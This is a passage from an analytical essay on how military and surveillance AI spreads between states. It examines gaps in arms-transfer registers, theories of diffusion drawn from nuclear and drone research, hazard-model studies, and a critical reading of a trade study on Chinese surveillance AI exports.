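Several independent sources can give a better estimate, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose newspapers report 20 of the transfers to closed states, customs records show 15, and six transfers appear in both. The newspapers reported six of the 15 transfers in the customs records, or 40 percent, so they probably reported about 40 percent of all the transfers. Dividing 20 by 0.4 gives 50, the correct total.

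This estimate depends on the sources being independent. If journalists had taken some stories from the customs records, so that 12 transfers appeared in both, the same calculation would give 25, half the true number. The estimate also omits transfers that neither source could detect, and downloaded models never pass through customs.

Detection rates can also change over time. If reporters became more interested in closed states and found 60 percent of the transfers to them, the count would rise by half, from 20 to 30, while the true number stayed at 50.

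Governments differ greatly in how open they are about arms exports. According to *Info on the arms trade* (2021), a guide from the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), China publishes no information on its arms exports, while the United States, the United Kingdom and EU members generally publish the most, with serious gaps. CAAT campaigns against the trade, but anyone can check its description of what governments publish. Some data sets may not understate Chinese exports, because Western journalists may pursue Chinese deals harder than Western ones. Without estimates of the share of each country's deals that is detected, even the direction of the error is uncertain.

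### What arms-transfer registers leave out

SIPRI's arms-transfers database, the obvious place to look for transfers, does not cover transfers of technology. It lists deals since 1950, with the supplier, recipient, type of weapon, number and dates. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* explains that the database covers only major weapons because public information is inadequate for tracking everything else. The supplier and recipient must each be a state, a rebel force or an international organisation, and the supplier must voluntarily hand over equipment that has a military purpose.

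These rules work well for tanks and frigates. The table applies them to kinds of transfer that matter for AI.

| Case | SIPRI's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Military researchers adapt a downloaded model | Leaves out technology transfers | Missing |
| An army buys small civilian drones for reconnaissance | Counts such drones only from 150 kg | Missing |
| Nvidia processors reach Russia through grey-market suppliers | Leaves out components except a short list, such as certain engines and radars | Missing |
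| A police force imports face-recognition cameras | Counts surveillance sensors only with a range of at least 25 km | Missing |
| A state exports loitering munitions | Counts them as missiles | Present, as missiles |
| A state exports an armoured vehicle with a built-in language model | Counts armoured vehicles | Present, as a vehicle |

In the last two cases, the database records the weapon but not its AI, unless someone mentions the AI in the comments field. If the exporter later sent a software update that let the munition choose its own targets, the update would not count as a delivery.

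SIPRI's unit of measurement is also unsuited to AI models. To compare deliveries of different weapons, its researchers use a trend-indicator value based on the known production costs of a core set of weapons. They value an F-15 of the kind Qatar received at 75 million units, so the six aircraft came to 450 million. When they don't know a weapon's production cost, they compare it with the core weapons on weight, speed, range, payload, electronics and other features. This method could not give a sensible value to a copy of a model, which costs almost nothing to make and has no weight or range.

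SIPRI can't fairly be blamed for this, because its staff depend on open sources that are often incomplete and contradictory, even about the number of aircraft in a deal, so they have to make cautious estimates. They also revise what the database covers, adding radar systems in the 1980s and changing the coverage again in 2006. An apparently older page, SIPRI's *Coverage*, counts reconnaissance drones from 20 kg and includes deliveries that lacked proper government authorisation, both of which the current rules leave out. SIPRI applies such changes to the whole database so that old and new years remain comparable. A category for AI software would be hard to add this way, because nobody kept the records needed to fill in the earlier years.

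Governments also report to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, which is even less useful. The World Peace Foundation's *How big is the International Arms Trade* (2018) notes that the register omits all military electronics for command, communications, surveillance and targeting, where armies have found many of their uses for AI. Many states do not report at all. China, France and Italy, for example, did not report for 2015.

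### Causes on the researchers' side

Some of the imbalance may come from researchers and their funders. Observers often mention classified data, a preoccupation with the United States and China, language barriers and funding tied to national competition, but the evidence for these explanations is uneven.

The problem of classified or undisclosed data is the best documented. The World Peace Foundation compared two American series on the arms trade, the Congressional Research Service's and WMEAT, with the export reports of European governments. For some EU countries, the American figures were substantially lower. The American compilers do not disclose their sources, so outsiders cannot judge whether they had good grounds for rejecting the official European numbers. Officials may well hold similar data on AI, but outsiders can only guess how much they hold or how good it is.

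Research on AI innovation and acquisition tends to focus on the United States and China, as in Stanford's comparison of notable models and CSET's counts of PLA contracts, although the Defense AI Observatory has covered 25 countries. This focus may cause the neglect of proliferation, but that is conjecture. A scholar who spends a career on the PLA will probably not notice a sale to a small African army. But interest in China has also produced some of the best-documented cases of proliferation, including ChatBIT.

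There is only a hint that language barriers make proliferation harder to observe. SIPRI's examples of its most frequently used sources include *Defense News* and *Jane's Defence Weekly*, both in English, as well as newspapers and government publications. If researchers studying the spread of AI rely on a similar mix, they will miss deals that only a local newspaper reported. This is plausible, and a team could easily test it by searching for one country's deals in both English and the local language and comparing the results.

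The most speculative of these explanations is that research on proliferation is short of funding. GovAI introduces Steckler's study of the American military by asking whether the United States can maintain its military edge, a question that researchers can often get money to study, but this framing doesn't show who paid for the study or what they wanted. The funders that some papers name are evidence against the explanation. Vaynman and Volpe had support from the MacArthur Foundation and from an American government office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and five European governments and Microsoft helped pay for Puscas's report. Money for work on limiting the spread of weapons therefore exists, but we would need to compare grant totals to know whether it is scarce.

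### Whether secrecy explains the difference

Armies hide what they buy, so secrecy surrounds the acquisition of dual-use AI as well as its proliferation. Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain why researchers know more about acquisition.

Acquisition leaves evidence even when the buyer is secretive, because the buyer depends on other people. Even the PLA publishes contract notices, since suppliers have to know what to bid for. A large programme also employs many people for years, and some of them will talk, as Steckler's interviews with insiders show. A captain who downloads a model needs no bidders and no programme office. How easily a transaction can be observed therefore depends on how much it forces people to write down or share, which varies a great deal within proliferation. A state that sells an armed drone to another state produces a contract, an export licence and a training course,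 whereas distillation might produce only a bill for the use of a commercial model.

Difficulty of observation cannot fully explain the lag in research either. Vaynman and Volpe put recent drones in the same dead zone as cyber weapons, yet researchers have written a good deal about how drones spread, partly because a drone in use is visible and often leaves wreckage. Nuclear programmes are among the most secret government activities, but the literature on nuclear proliferation is enormous. Its scholars can draw on a treaty, an agency with inspectors, and archives. Vaynman and Volpe could quote American intelligence estimates from the 1950s and 1960s because the government has since declassified them. Comparable documents on military AI may stay classified for decades.

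Chips are easier to trace than model weights, so comparing research on the two would help show why research on proliferation lags. If researchers have learned much more about how chips reach forbidden buyers than about how models do, the difficulty of observing proliferation probably explains most of the lag. If they have neglected both, the choices of researchers and funders matter more.

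## Theories of spread and evidence from nuclear weapons and drones

Researchers have recorded few transfers of military AI, so forecasts of who will get it next rely heavily on theories developed for other weapons. The four theories that matter most for AI differ on whether the main obstacle is reorganisation, a lack of engineering know-how, a weak civilian economy or a lack of access, and therefore on how soon AI will strengthen small armies and armed groups.

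### Four theories and how they could fail

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who adopts a military innovation depends on adoption capacity, meaning the ability to pay for the innovation and make the organisational changes it requires. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and organisational change, and few navies operate them. Suicide bombing costs little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it would have disrupted their organisation. A technology that is cheap but requires major organisational change can therefore favour newcomers over established powers.

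Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli put more weight on engineering in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They argue that to fight with advanced drones, an army needs an industry that can build them, an organisation that can run them, and supporting infrastructure such as bases and communications links. Copying the aircraft meets only some of these needs. As weapons become more complex, more of the knowledge behind them stays with the firms and teams that made them, so a rival who has the plans may still be unable to reproduce the weapon.

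Jeffrey Ding, who coined the term "innovation fallacy", and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity. Hickey cites their example of electrified warships, which ran faster, communicated better and were harder to detect. Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to change armed forces slowly, through many improvements of this kind, and to favour countries whose civilian industries have already learned to use it. Hickey agrees that states gain power when a technology spreads through their economies. But if he is right that militaries can cheaply convert foundation models to military use, AI could change armed forces faster than electricity did.

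Many people who worry about AI misuse expect cheap software to spread quickly to weak actors. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list conditions that make such spread more likely, such as downloadable weights, easy modification and low hardware needs. They cite GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that is small enough to deploy easily. They also argue that attackers often have an advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They derived their list from known examples and did not measure how fast any model spread. They note that people with little technical knowledge or poor internet access may be unable to use AI to defend themselves, but the same limits should also hold back poorly equipped attackers.

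| Theory | Prediction for AI | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Free models reach most armies, but armies that can retrain and reorganise gain the most | Rigid, poorly funded forces gain as much from the same model as flexible ones |
| Complexity (Gilli and Gilli) | Second-rank armies get single tools but can't copy large integrated systems | One of them builds a targeting system as good as the Pentagon's Maven from downloaded models and its own engineering |
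| General-purpose technology (Ding and Dafoe) | Many modest gains over decades, largest where civilian industry uses AI widely | A country with little civilian AI gains a large and lasting military advantage within a few years |
| Cheap software (Corsi and colleagues) | Armed groups and poor states make effective use of capable models soon after their open release | Years after the release they still don't use them, or do no better with them |

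An armed group that translates its propaganda with a chatbot fits all four theories, so examples of this kind don't help us choose between them. A second-rank army that bought a targeting system abroad wouldn't refute Gilli and Gilli, because their claim is about copying. The predictions are also vague about timing, so unless someone defines "soon" or "a few years" in advance, a defender of any of these theories can always say that more time is needed.

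Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives another reason to expect slow gains in combat. Commercial AI does well where companies have plenty of data, many chances to train and a reliable legal system, whereas wars are rare and unpredictable, and information from them is poor. Lindsay therefore expects militaries to use AI mostly in their more orderly work and to add more procedures to support it. He also joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, which looks too sceptical now that American forces have used Maven to help strike thousands of targets in Iran. But Maven's success does little to weaken the rest of his argument, because an office with trained analysts and a steady supply of satellite images is about as orderly a setting as war offers.

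### Montgomery's four stages

Some of the apparent disagreement between the theories arises because they concern different stages in the spread of a technology. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery separates four stages. In the first, which he calls diffusion (a narrower use of the word than usual), new users gain access to the technology. Other states can block access with export controls, sabotage, better cyber security, closer monitoring or regulation.

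Adoption happens when users put a technology into production or widespread use. They may lack tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Complex technology makes mistakes easy to make and hard to diagnose. New users may also lack the engineers, materials, money or institutional maturity that the original designers took for granted.

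Integration means altering existing systems to make room for the technology. It can fail because those systems are too intricate to rearrange, the government runs the programme badly, the armed forces resist, or the country can't make its own parts. Sometimes leaders don't want the result enough. Montgomery thinks weak motivation helped keep Japan, Sweden and Switzerland from going beyond exploring nuclear weapons, though he admits motivation is hard to study.

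The last stage is stabilisation, in which other states try to contain or reverse the effects. They can strengthen norms, agree on confidence-building measures or arms control, or persuade the new holder to keep its civilian and military versions visibly separate.

Montgomery's main example is the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which he chose because it looks like a case where spread should have worked. Khan stole plans for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans contained errors and gaps and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue this one. Montgomery cites the physicist Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years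 to complete its design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two on average. Iran recognised that its inherited design was poor but could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009.

The network's customers all used the same parts, which made the trade easier to spot. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a consignment from the factory, which made it possible to intercept the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*.

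Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed nuclear proliferation overall. This is a bold claim, because it depends on how fast Pakistan, Iran and Libya would have moved without Khan, which nobody can observe. Pakistan did get the bomb. North Korea chose a better Pakistani centrifuge design, was probably making the parts itself by 2009, and has a larger stockpile as a result, although its first test in 2006 used plutonium. The history of these programmes is much better evidence that someone who has the plans may still be years away from a working programme.

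Some of these barriers are far lower for an open-weight model. Access costs almost nothing, and export controls can at most limit the chips that run it. Users can also run the model without its makers' tacit knowledge. A team that sets it up wrongly will often find out within minutes, whereas a centrifuge designer may need years to find a flaw. A language model can also supply some of the skill its user lacks, by explaining an error message or writing the code that connects it to a database, provided the user can tell good advice from bad. A network that passed models around would be harder to expose than Khan's because there would be no parts to trace. But integration remains difficult, as the American military found with autonomous drones.

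Montgomery expects AI to make little net difference to nuclear proliferation, because it might help a state design centrifuge components quickly but might also help inspectors find the factory. His forecast doesn't cover how far military AI itself will spread. Several of the works he cites on AI's fragility date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so his doubts about what AI can do need fresh evidence.

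### How a hazard model works

To test theories of spread, political scientists often list every state in every year and mark the year in which each one acquired the weapon. They can then fit a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive:

h(t) = h0(t)·exp(βx)

The hazard h(t) is roughly the chance that a state without the weapon acquires it in year t. The variable x is a feature of the state, and β measures how strongly that feature raises or lowers the hazard. The baseline h0(t) is the hazard for a state where x is zero, and it can change over time, for example as prices fall. If β is zero, exp(βx) equals 1 and the feature makes no difference.

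Suppose x is 1 for states with a territorial dispute and 0 for the rest, the baseline hazard is 2 percent a year, and β is 0.7. Since exp(0.7) is about 2, a state with a dispute has a hazard of about 4 percent. After ten years, about 18 percent of the states without disputes would have the weapon, compared with about 34 percent of the states with them. If a new exporter then raised the baseline to 5 percent, the hazard for states with disputes would rise to 10 percent, because the ratio stays at two in this model. The effects of several features multiply, so if a great power's promise of protection halved the hazard, a state with both a dispute and a protector would be back at the baseline.

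To estimate β, researchers compare the states that acquired the weapon with all the states that could have done so at the time. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 have disputes and ten acquire the weapon. If disputes made no difference, about two of those ten would be states with disputes. If five are, the estimated multiplier is about four, because 20 states with four times the usual hazard have the same total hazard as the other 80. (This ignores the small change as states acquire the weapon and leave the pool.) The comparison requires data on states that never acquire the weapon, which case studies of successful buyers would lack.

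### What the studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the process of acquiring nuclear weapons into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models and a related method that estimates a state's chance of being at each stage. Proliferation was strongly associated with economic development and external threats. It was also associated with the lack of a security guarantee from a great power and with weak integration into the world economy.

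Regimes built around one ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons at a higher rate than others, but they succeed less often because they govern badly, according to Montgomery's summary of research that distinguishes between types of dictatorship. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), which is part of this research, noted that earlier studies had repeatedly found little or no effect of regime type on the decision to pursue nuclear weapons. Those studies may have missed the pattern because they grouped personal dictatorships with other autocracies.

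Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, built what they describe as the first systematic data set on drone proliferation. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that mixed the two. A state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated drones, as Horowitz's theory and Gilli and Gilli's both imply.

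Using data for 1994 to 2019, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, found that regime type had no significant effect on which states pursued and obtained armed drones until 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do so. The researchers attribute this change to China, which began exporting armed drones and made them easier to get, particularly for non-democracies. States that sought higher status were also more likely to pursue armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2020), a popular account, lists countries that had used armed drones against insurgents and terrorists, such as Nigeria against Boko Haram and Iraq against Islamic State.

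The two drone studies differ on regime type, although the same people worked on both. In the earlier study, mixed regimes differed from both democracies and autocracies. In the later one, the main difference was between democracies and all other regimes, and it appeared only after 2010. The second result may not last either, because a change in suppliers can change which buyers look most likely. Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that Chinese exports of the larger armed types have declined as Turkey has taken over the market, and that the Netherlands, Spain and Italy had armed their American-supplied drones within the previous two years.

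### Too few cases and too many ways to count them

These studies have less data than their size suggests. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz count eighteen countries with armed drones in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, which covers 2001 to 2019. A data set with one row per year for each of 150 states from 1994 to 2019 would have 3,900 rows but only about eighteen acquisitions, and those carry most of the information about which states acquire armed drones. Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945, including South Africa, which gave its weapons up.

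With so few events, the estimates are fragile. In the example of 100 states and ten acquisitions, the multiplier of four depends on five acquisitions by states with disputes. If a researcher reclassified one of those five states as having no dispute, the estimate would fall to about 2.8. Even without that change, the usual margin of error around four would run from roughly one, meaning no effect, to more than ten.

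Researchers disagree about how many countries have acquired armed drones. In March 2020 the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* counted 95 countries with active military drones, of which only 12 were confirmed to be operating armed ones. Another 22 were buying or developing armed drones, or had used them before but probably no longer had any. The total is therefore between 12 and 34, depending on how a researcher treats those 22. *Unmanned Ambitions*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, counted 24. Some of the difference may be due to timing, but much of it probably reflects different definitions. The definition of a drone is also becoming less clear. According to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, improvements in guidance, propulsion and payload are making drones built for one-way attacks more like short-range missiles.

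Nuclear scholars face the same difficulty with weapons programmes. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, recorded two stages, a weapons programme and possession, while Singh and Way recorded three, so a government that only explored the idea might count in one data set but not the other. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under other reasonable dates. They also object that studies leave out prestige and bureaucratic power and use poor proxies for some concepts.

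*Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell, 2016) tested 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as significant causes of proliferation, using three methods. Extreme bounds analysis reruns a model with many combinations of other variables to see whether a result holds up. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and checks its predictions against the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees, which can pick up relationships that a simple equation would miss. Most of the variables did not strongly explain past proliferation, and even more failed to improve predictions.

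Theories of nuclear proliferation are hard to test by prediction because it is so rare. Someone who predicted every year since 1945 that no state would get the bomb would have been right more than 99 percent of the time without learning anything about proliferation. So few states were proliferating in any single year that modellers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested their model on past years instead. They also treated Singh and Way's categories as correct, so any mistakes in those categories would have carried over into the test.

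Solingen and Malnight (2023) agree with most of Bell's criticism in their reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, and add that experts already knew how limited the statistics were. They argue that even a good theory can fail Bell's test if researchers measure it badly. For example, researchers often use trade's share of the economy as a sign that a government wants to join the world market, but South Korea's president Park Chung-hee turned his country outwards in 1964, when it still traded very little. Most models also add up the separate effects of their variables, although a threat may matter only under certain kinds of government.

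Solingen has an interest in this argument because her own theory, that governments favouring open economies tend to give up nuclear weapons, relies on a political variable that was not among Bell's 31. She and Malnight support the theory with detailed case comparisons, which are better than regressions for tracing causes but harder for outsiders to repeat. Their reply still corrects a possible misreading of Bell, who accepts that a weak correlation doesn't prove a variable has no effect.

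Some scholars have responded by building better statistical models. In *Predicting Proliferation* (2016), Kaplow and Gartzke designed a model to predict cases outside the data used to fit it, which most earlier researchers had not tried to do. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow questions the assumption that the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945. Nuclear technology has become easier to get since 1945, and the treaties and inspections that now restrain states did not exist then.

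### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Research on drones is a closer guide to the spread of military AI than research on nuclear weapons. Drones are dual-use, many states buy them instead of inventing them, and some now carry AI. It is reasonable to expect that threats, technological capacity, a wish for status and the willingness of exporters to sell also influence the spread of loitering munitions and other weapons that use AI. The finding about China also suggests that when developers in one country release strong open models, they may change who can get military AI as abruptly as a new drone exporter did, and that governments refused by other suppliers may benefit most.

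The spread of small drones shows why studies of states and large aircraft are not enough. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, while the number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six to 91, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. The cheap-software theory would predict this, although a drone is not software. Montgomery notes that an adversary's shot-down aircraft can also be a source of technology, which few theories of supply allow for.

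Nuclear weapons are a much worse guide to the spread of AI, mainly because they need fissile material. The closest equivalent in AI is the large stock of advanced chips needed to train a frontier model, so the comparison helps explain who can build such models but not who can run them. The date of acquisition also matters much less for AI, because language models become outdated much faster than bombs, and one from 2023 is already far behind current ones.

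Hazard models have a further problem with AI, because they depend on differences in when countries acquire a technology. If a company published a useful military model and every army downloaded it within the year, researchers would have no non-acquirers to compare with the acquirers, so they could not estimate how wealth, threats or regime type affect access. These factors could still determine which armies use the model regularly.

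A better design would date Montgomery's stages separately for each state. Researchers could record the first documented military use of a language model, the first unit to use one routinely and the first connection to a command system, then fit a hazard model to each step. If Horowitz is right, organisational flexibility should matter little for the first step and a great deal for the later ones. If the cheap-software view is right, weak states should pass through all the steps about as fast as strong ones. Uneven detection could still spoil the results by making adoption look faster in open states, where journalists can ask more questions.

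## Trade records of surveillance AI

To find out which countries are likely to receive a technology, researchers need a long list of dated transfers. Surveillance AI, meaning face recognition and the camera networks and software around it, is the technology for which economists have come closest to such a list. This is because police forces and cities buy it in large, visible projects that sellers like to advertise.

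In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected records of 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. They first circulated the study in January 2023, and the figures here come from the 2025 version. In May 2026 Kao still listed it on his website as invited for resubmission to the *American Economic Review*.

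"Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" reports that China has an advantage in the surveillance AI trade, and that autocracies and weak democracies buy more of this technology than their other imports would suggest. It also finds that these governments are more likely to buy it from China in years of unrest.

### How the team found the deals

The team started from the bibliography of a 2019 report on AI surveillance by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The bibliography lists about 1,300 sources on 75 countries. The team downloaded the texts and used software to extract companies, countries and dates. Research assistants then checked whether each source described an actual sale across a border, and only 313 did.

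Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and never meant his report to be a complete record of sales. The team therefore searched the website of every firm he had named, along with news about those firms. They went through 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. They then repeated the search for firms they had not yet covered among the 2,878 surveillance-AI companies in Capital IQ, a financial database, which raised the total to 1,636 deals.

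As a test, the researchers reread all 206 Google documents that their procedure had rejected and found two real deals among them. The software therefore rarely misses a deal in a document it is given, but this test can't measure how many deals never produced a document.

The deals vary widely. They include a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos, security equipment that the German firm Bosch supplied for the Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macao Bridge, and Israeli software that helped Brazil's federal police pursue a drug smuggler. Each counts once, although a bridge's security system is a much milder form of surveillance than a city-wide policing network. The list also includes sales to private companies, on the reasoning that many of them are government subcontractors. The main analysis covers only the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals.

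China made 250 of the 1,636 deals (about 15 percent) and the United States 215 (about 13 percent), so the other 34 exporting countries made more than two-thirds. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese firms reached 83 and American firms 57. Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale* claims that Chinese firms now "dwarf" Western ones in exporting surveillance infrastructure, but these counts don't support that. Chinese deals could still be larger on average. The team found prices for only about 5 percent of deals, and among those the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest.

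Feldstein (2022) reports in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, make nearly 40 percent of the surveillance cameras sold worldwide. Much of the disagreement about Chinese dominance probably arises because some people count cameras and others count contracts.

### China's comparative advantage

A country has a comparative advantage in a product when it does better in that product, relative to its other products, than other countries do. China exports a lot of nearly everything, so a long list of Chinese AI deals would not show that it has a comparative advantage in AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared AI deals with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robotics, drones and genomics, using United Nations customs data for 2000 to 2020. Customs officials have no product code for AI. The team matched the other technologies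 to 16 product codes, but the match is loose, since one code covers steam turbines.

For every exporter, importer and technology, they recorded 1 if the two countries had traded and 0 if they had not. They then fitted this equation:

trade = β0 + β1·China + β2·AI + β3·(China × AI) + controls

β1 compares China with other exporters in ordinary frontier technology. β2 compares AI with those other technologies for exporters in general. β3, the one that matters, is the extra that appears only when the exporter is China and the product is AI. The controls include the two countries' GDP and the distance between them.

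With those controls, China was 2.6 percentage points less likely than other exporters to have a given trade link in ordinary frontier technology, a statistically insignificant difference. In surveillance AI it was about 45 points more likely. The gap between the two figures, 47.4 points, is β3. It compares China's difference from other exporters in AI with its difference from them in other frontier technology. The study's text describes β3 as the amount by which Chinese AI exports are likelier than Chinese exports of other frontier technology. That can't be right, because another of its tables shows that China has fewer links in AI than in the other technologies.

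The team reports a standard error of 3 points, which probably understates the uncertainty because the estimate rests on a single country, China. As a better check, they repeated the calculation for each exporting country. The United States came second, more than 10 points behind China. The estimate for China was 38 points when they used only smart-city deals (networks of cameras and sensors that cover a town) and 49 when they excluded American exports.

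These checks don't remove one weakness in the comparison. Any recorded shipment in two decades creates a link in the customs data, while an AI link exists only if somebody publicised a deal. If Chinese companies publicise more of their deals than, say, French ones, the data would overstate China's advantage in AI.

The same economists offer an explanation for the advantage in an earlier study of China, *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that local unrest led officials to buy more face recognition, and that the firms with these contracts then developed more products and became more likely to export. Police contracts give firms access to street camera footage, which they can use to train their algorithms. Subsidies and other industrial policies also help, and the trade study doesn't try to separate these causes.

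### Which governments buy

On a simple count, mature democracies import more surveillance AI than other countries, averaging 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. The dividing line is a score of 7 on Polity, an index that rates political institutions from −10 to 10. Mature democracies are also richer, so the team controls for GDP and compares AI with other frontier imports.

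After these adjustments, autocracies and weak democracies are 3.8 points less likely than mature democracies to have a trade link in ordinary frontier technology, but only half a point less likely to have one in surveillance AI. The economists base their statement that such regimes are "more likely to import surveillance AI" on the 3.3-point difference between these two gaps. This finding is much more modest than the phrase suggests, because these regimes buy surveillance AI about as often as democracies of similar wealth do, while buying less of other advanced technology.

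Relative to its other frontier exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. The standard error is 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 40. The estimate for the United States was −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a single regression covering both exporters, China's tilt towards these regimes exceeded the American one by 32 points.

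They then looked for other explanations. Countries that received more Chinese aid were not more likely to import Chinese AI. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had banned some exports of this kind, which might have left the market to Chinese sellers. But the first ban dates from 2018, and the tilt was already 17 points in deals made up to 2017. That earlier estimate has a standard error of 10 points, so it is weak evidence by itself.

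The team separately tests only the deals from Carnegie's sources, and the Chinese estimates match those for deals up to 2017 to three decimal places in every column. The two samples may contain the same Chinese links, or someone may have pasted one table into the other. Either way, the two tests amount to one check.

Regime type was associated with one of the largest differences in imports from China. The team also tested 167 other features of importing countries and found equally striking differences for a few, such as a large labour force or high energy production.

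### Imports in years of unrest

The team measured unrest with the GDELT Project, which uses software to sort events in the world's news into types. They counted 18.4 million events as unrest, using a broad definition that covers twelve of GDELT's twenty main types, including protests, violence, demands, sanctions and expressions of disapproval. They then tested whether a country was more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when it had more unrest than usual. The table shows the change that goes with one standard deviation more unrest in the same year, with standard errors in brackets. Researchers usually treat an estimate as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

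| Imports | Importers | Basic model | With controls for trends, trade and GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese surveillance AI | Autocracies and weak democracies | 0.073 (0.041) | 0.097 (0.048) |
| Chinese smart-city AI only | Autocracies and weak democracies | 0.040 (0.023) | 0.056 (0.027) |
| Other Chinese frontier technology | Autocracies and weak democracies | 0.023 (0.061) | 0.039 (0.065) |
| Chinese surveillance AI | Mature democracies | −0.055 (0.049) | −0.071 (0.053) |
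| American surveillance AI | Autocracies and weak democracies | 0.110 (0.152) | 0.236 (0.139) |

The first row means that an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a Chinese deal in a year of unrest. The estimate from the basic model falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the estimate from the fuller model just reaches it. Imports did not rise in the two years before unrest, which the team takes as a sign that unrest caused the purchases.

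They also conclude that the demand is for Chinese technology in particular, because American exports show no significant response. The last row doesn't support this. The American estimates are larger than the Chinese ones but very imprecise, so we can't tell whether these governments turn to China in particular or to any willing seller.

Press attention may also affect the result, because in a year when journalists took more interest in a country, the data could include more of both its unrest and its AI deals.

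### What the data cannot show

Beraja and colleagues also found that political institutions declined more in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Across 46 autocracies and weak democracies, imports one standard deviation higher were associated with a fall of about 0.56 on an index of how fair and peaceful elections are, nearly as large as the usual spread among such countries. But the study doesn't show that surveillance AI caused the decline. The economists say that a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the imports and the decline. They found a similar pattern in purchases of Chinese arms, which fits that explanation.

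Some of the study's other results make this finding less certain. The decline was about as large when the AI came from the United States, though again less precisely estimated. In data restricted to smart-city projects, where governments are the explicit buyers, the estimate shrank to 0.21 with a standard error of 0.24, so the true effect might well be zero. The study also defines "high unrest" as above the median in the text but as more than one standard deviation above the mean in a note. Only one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

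The data also end when a deal becomes public, so they don't show whether the buyer ever got the system working. In his 2022 paper, Feldstein describes several systems that disappointed their owners. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. A Kenyan smart-city project had barely started after thirteen years. People he spoke to in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment "security theater". He also quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who judged rigorous evidence on the effect of Chinese surveillance platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent".

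A system that works badly may still frighten people. According to *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Feldstein believes that security agencies often exaggerate their systems' power, which may partly explain why fewer people protest once the agencies have them. If so, buying a system and announcing it could matter more than how well it recognises faces, and a list of announced deals would be a better guide to political effects than it first appears.

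Some deals never become public. Many Huawei contracts contain clauses that forbid the recipient to disclose information, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*. Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) relies on leaked files from Geedge Networks, a company that makes a commercial version of China's Great Firewall, the system that filters the country's internet. A search of company websites and news would probably miss sales that are revealed only through leaks. The economists did worry that American firms might not disclose their sales, and showed that one had publicised a sale to Kuwait. That single example is little evidence about Chinese firms, whose undisclosed sales would bias the results in the other direction.

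### Feldstein's index and the question of independence

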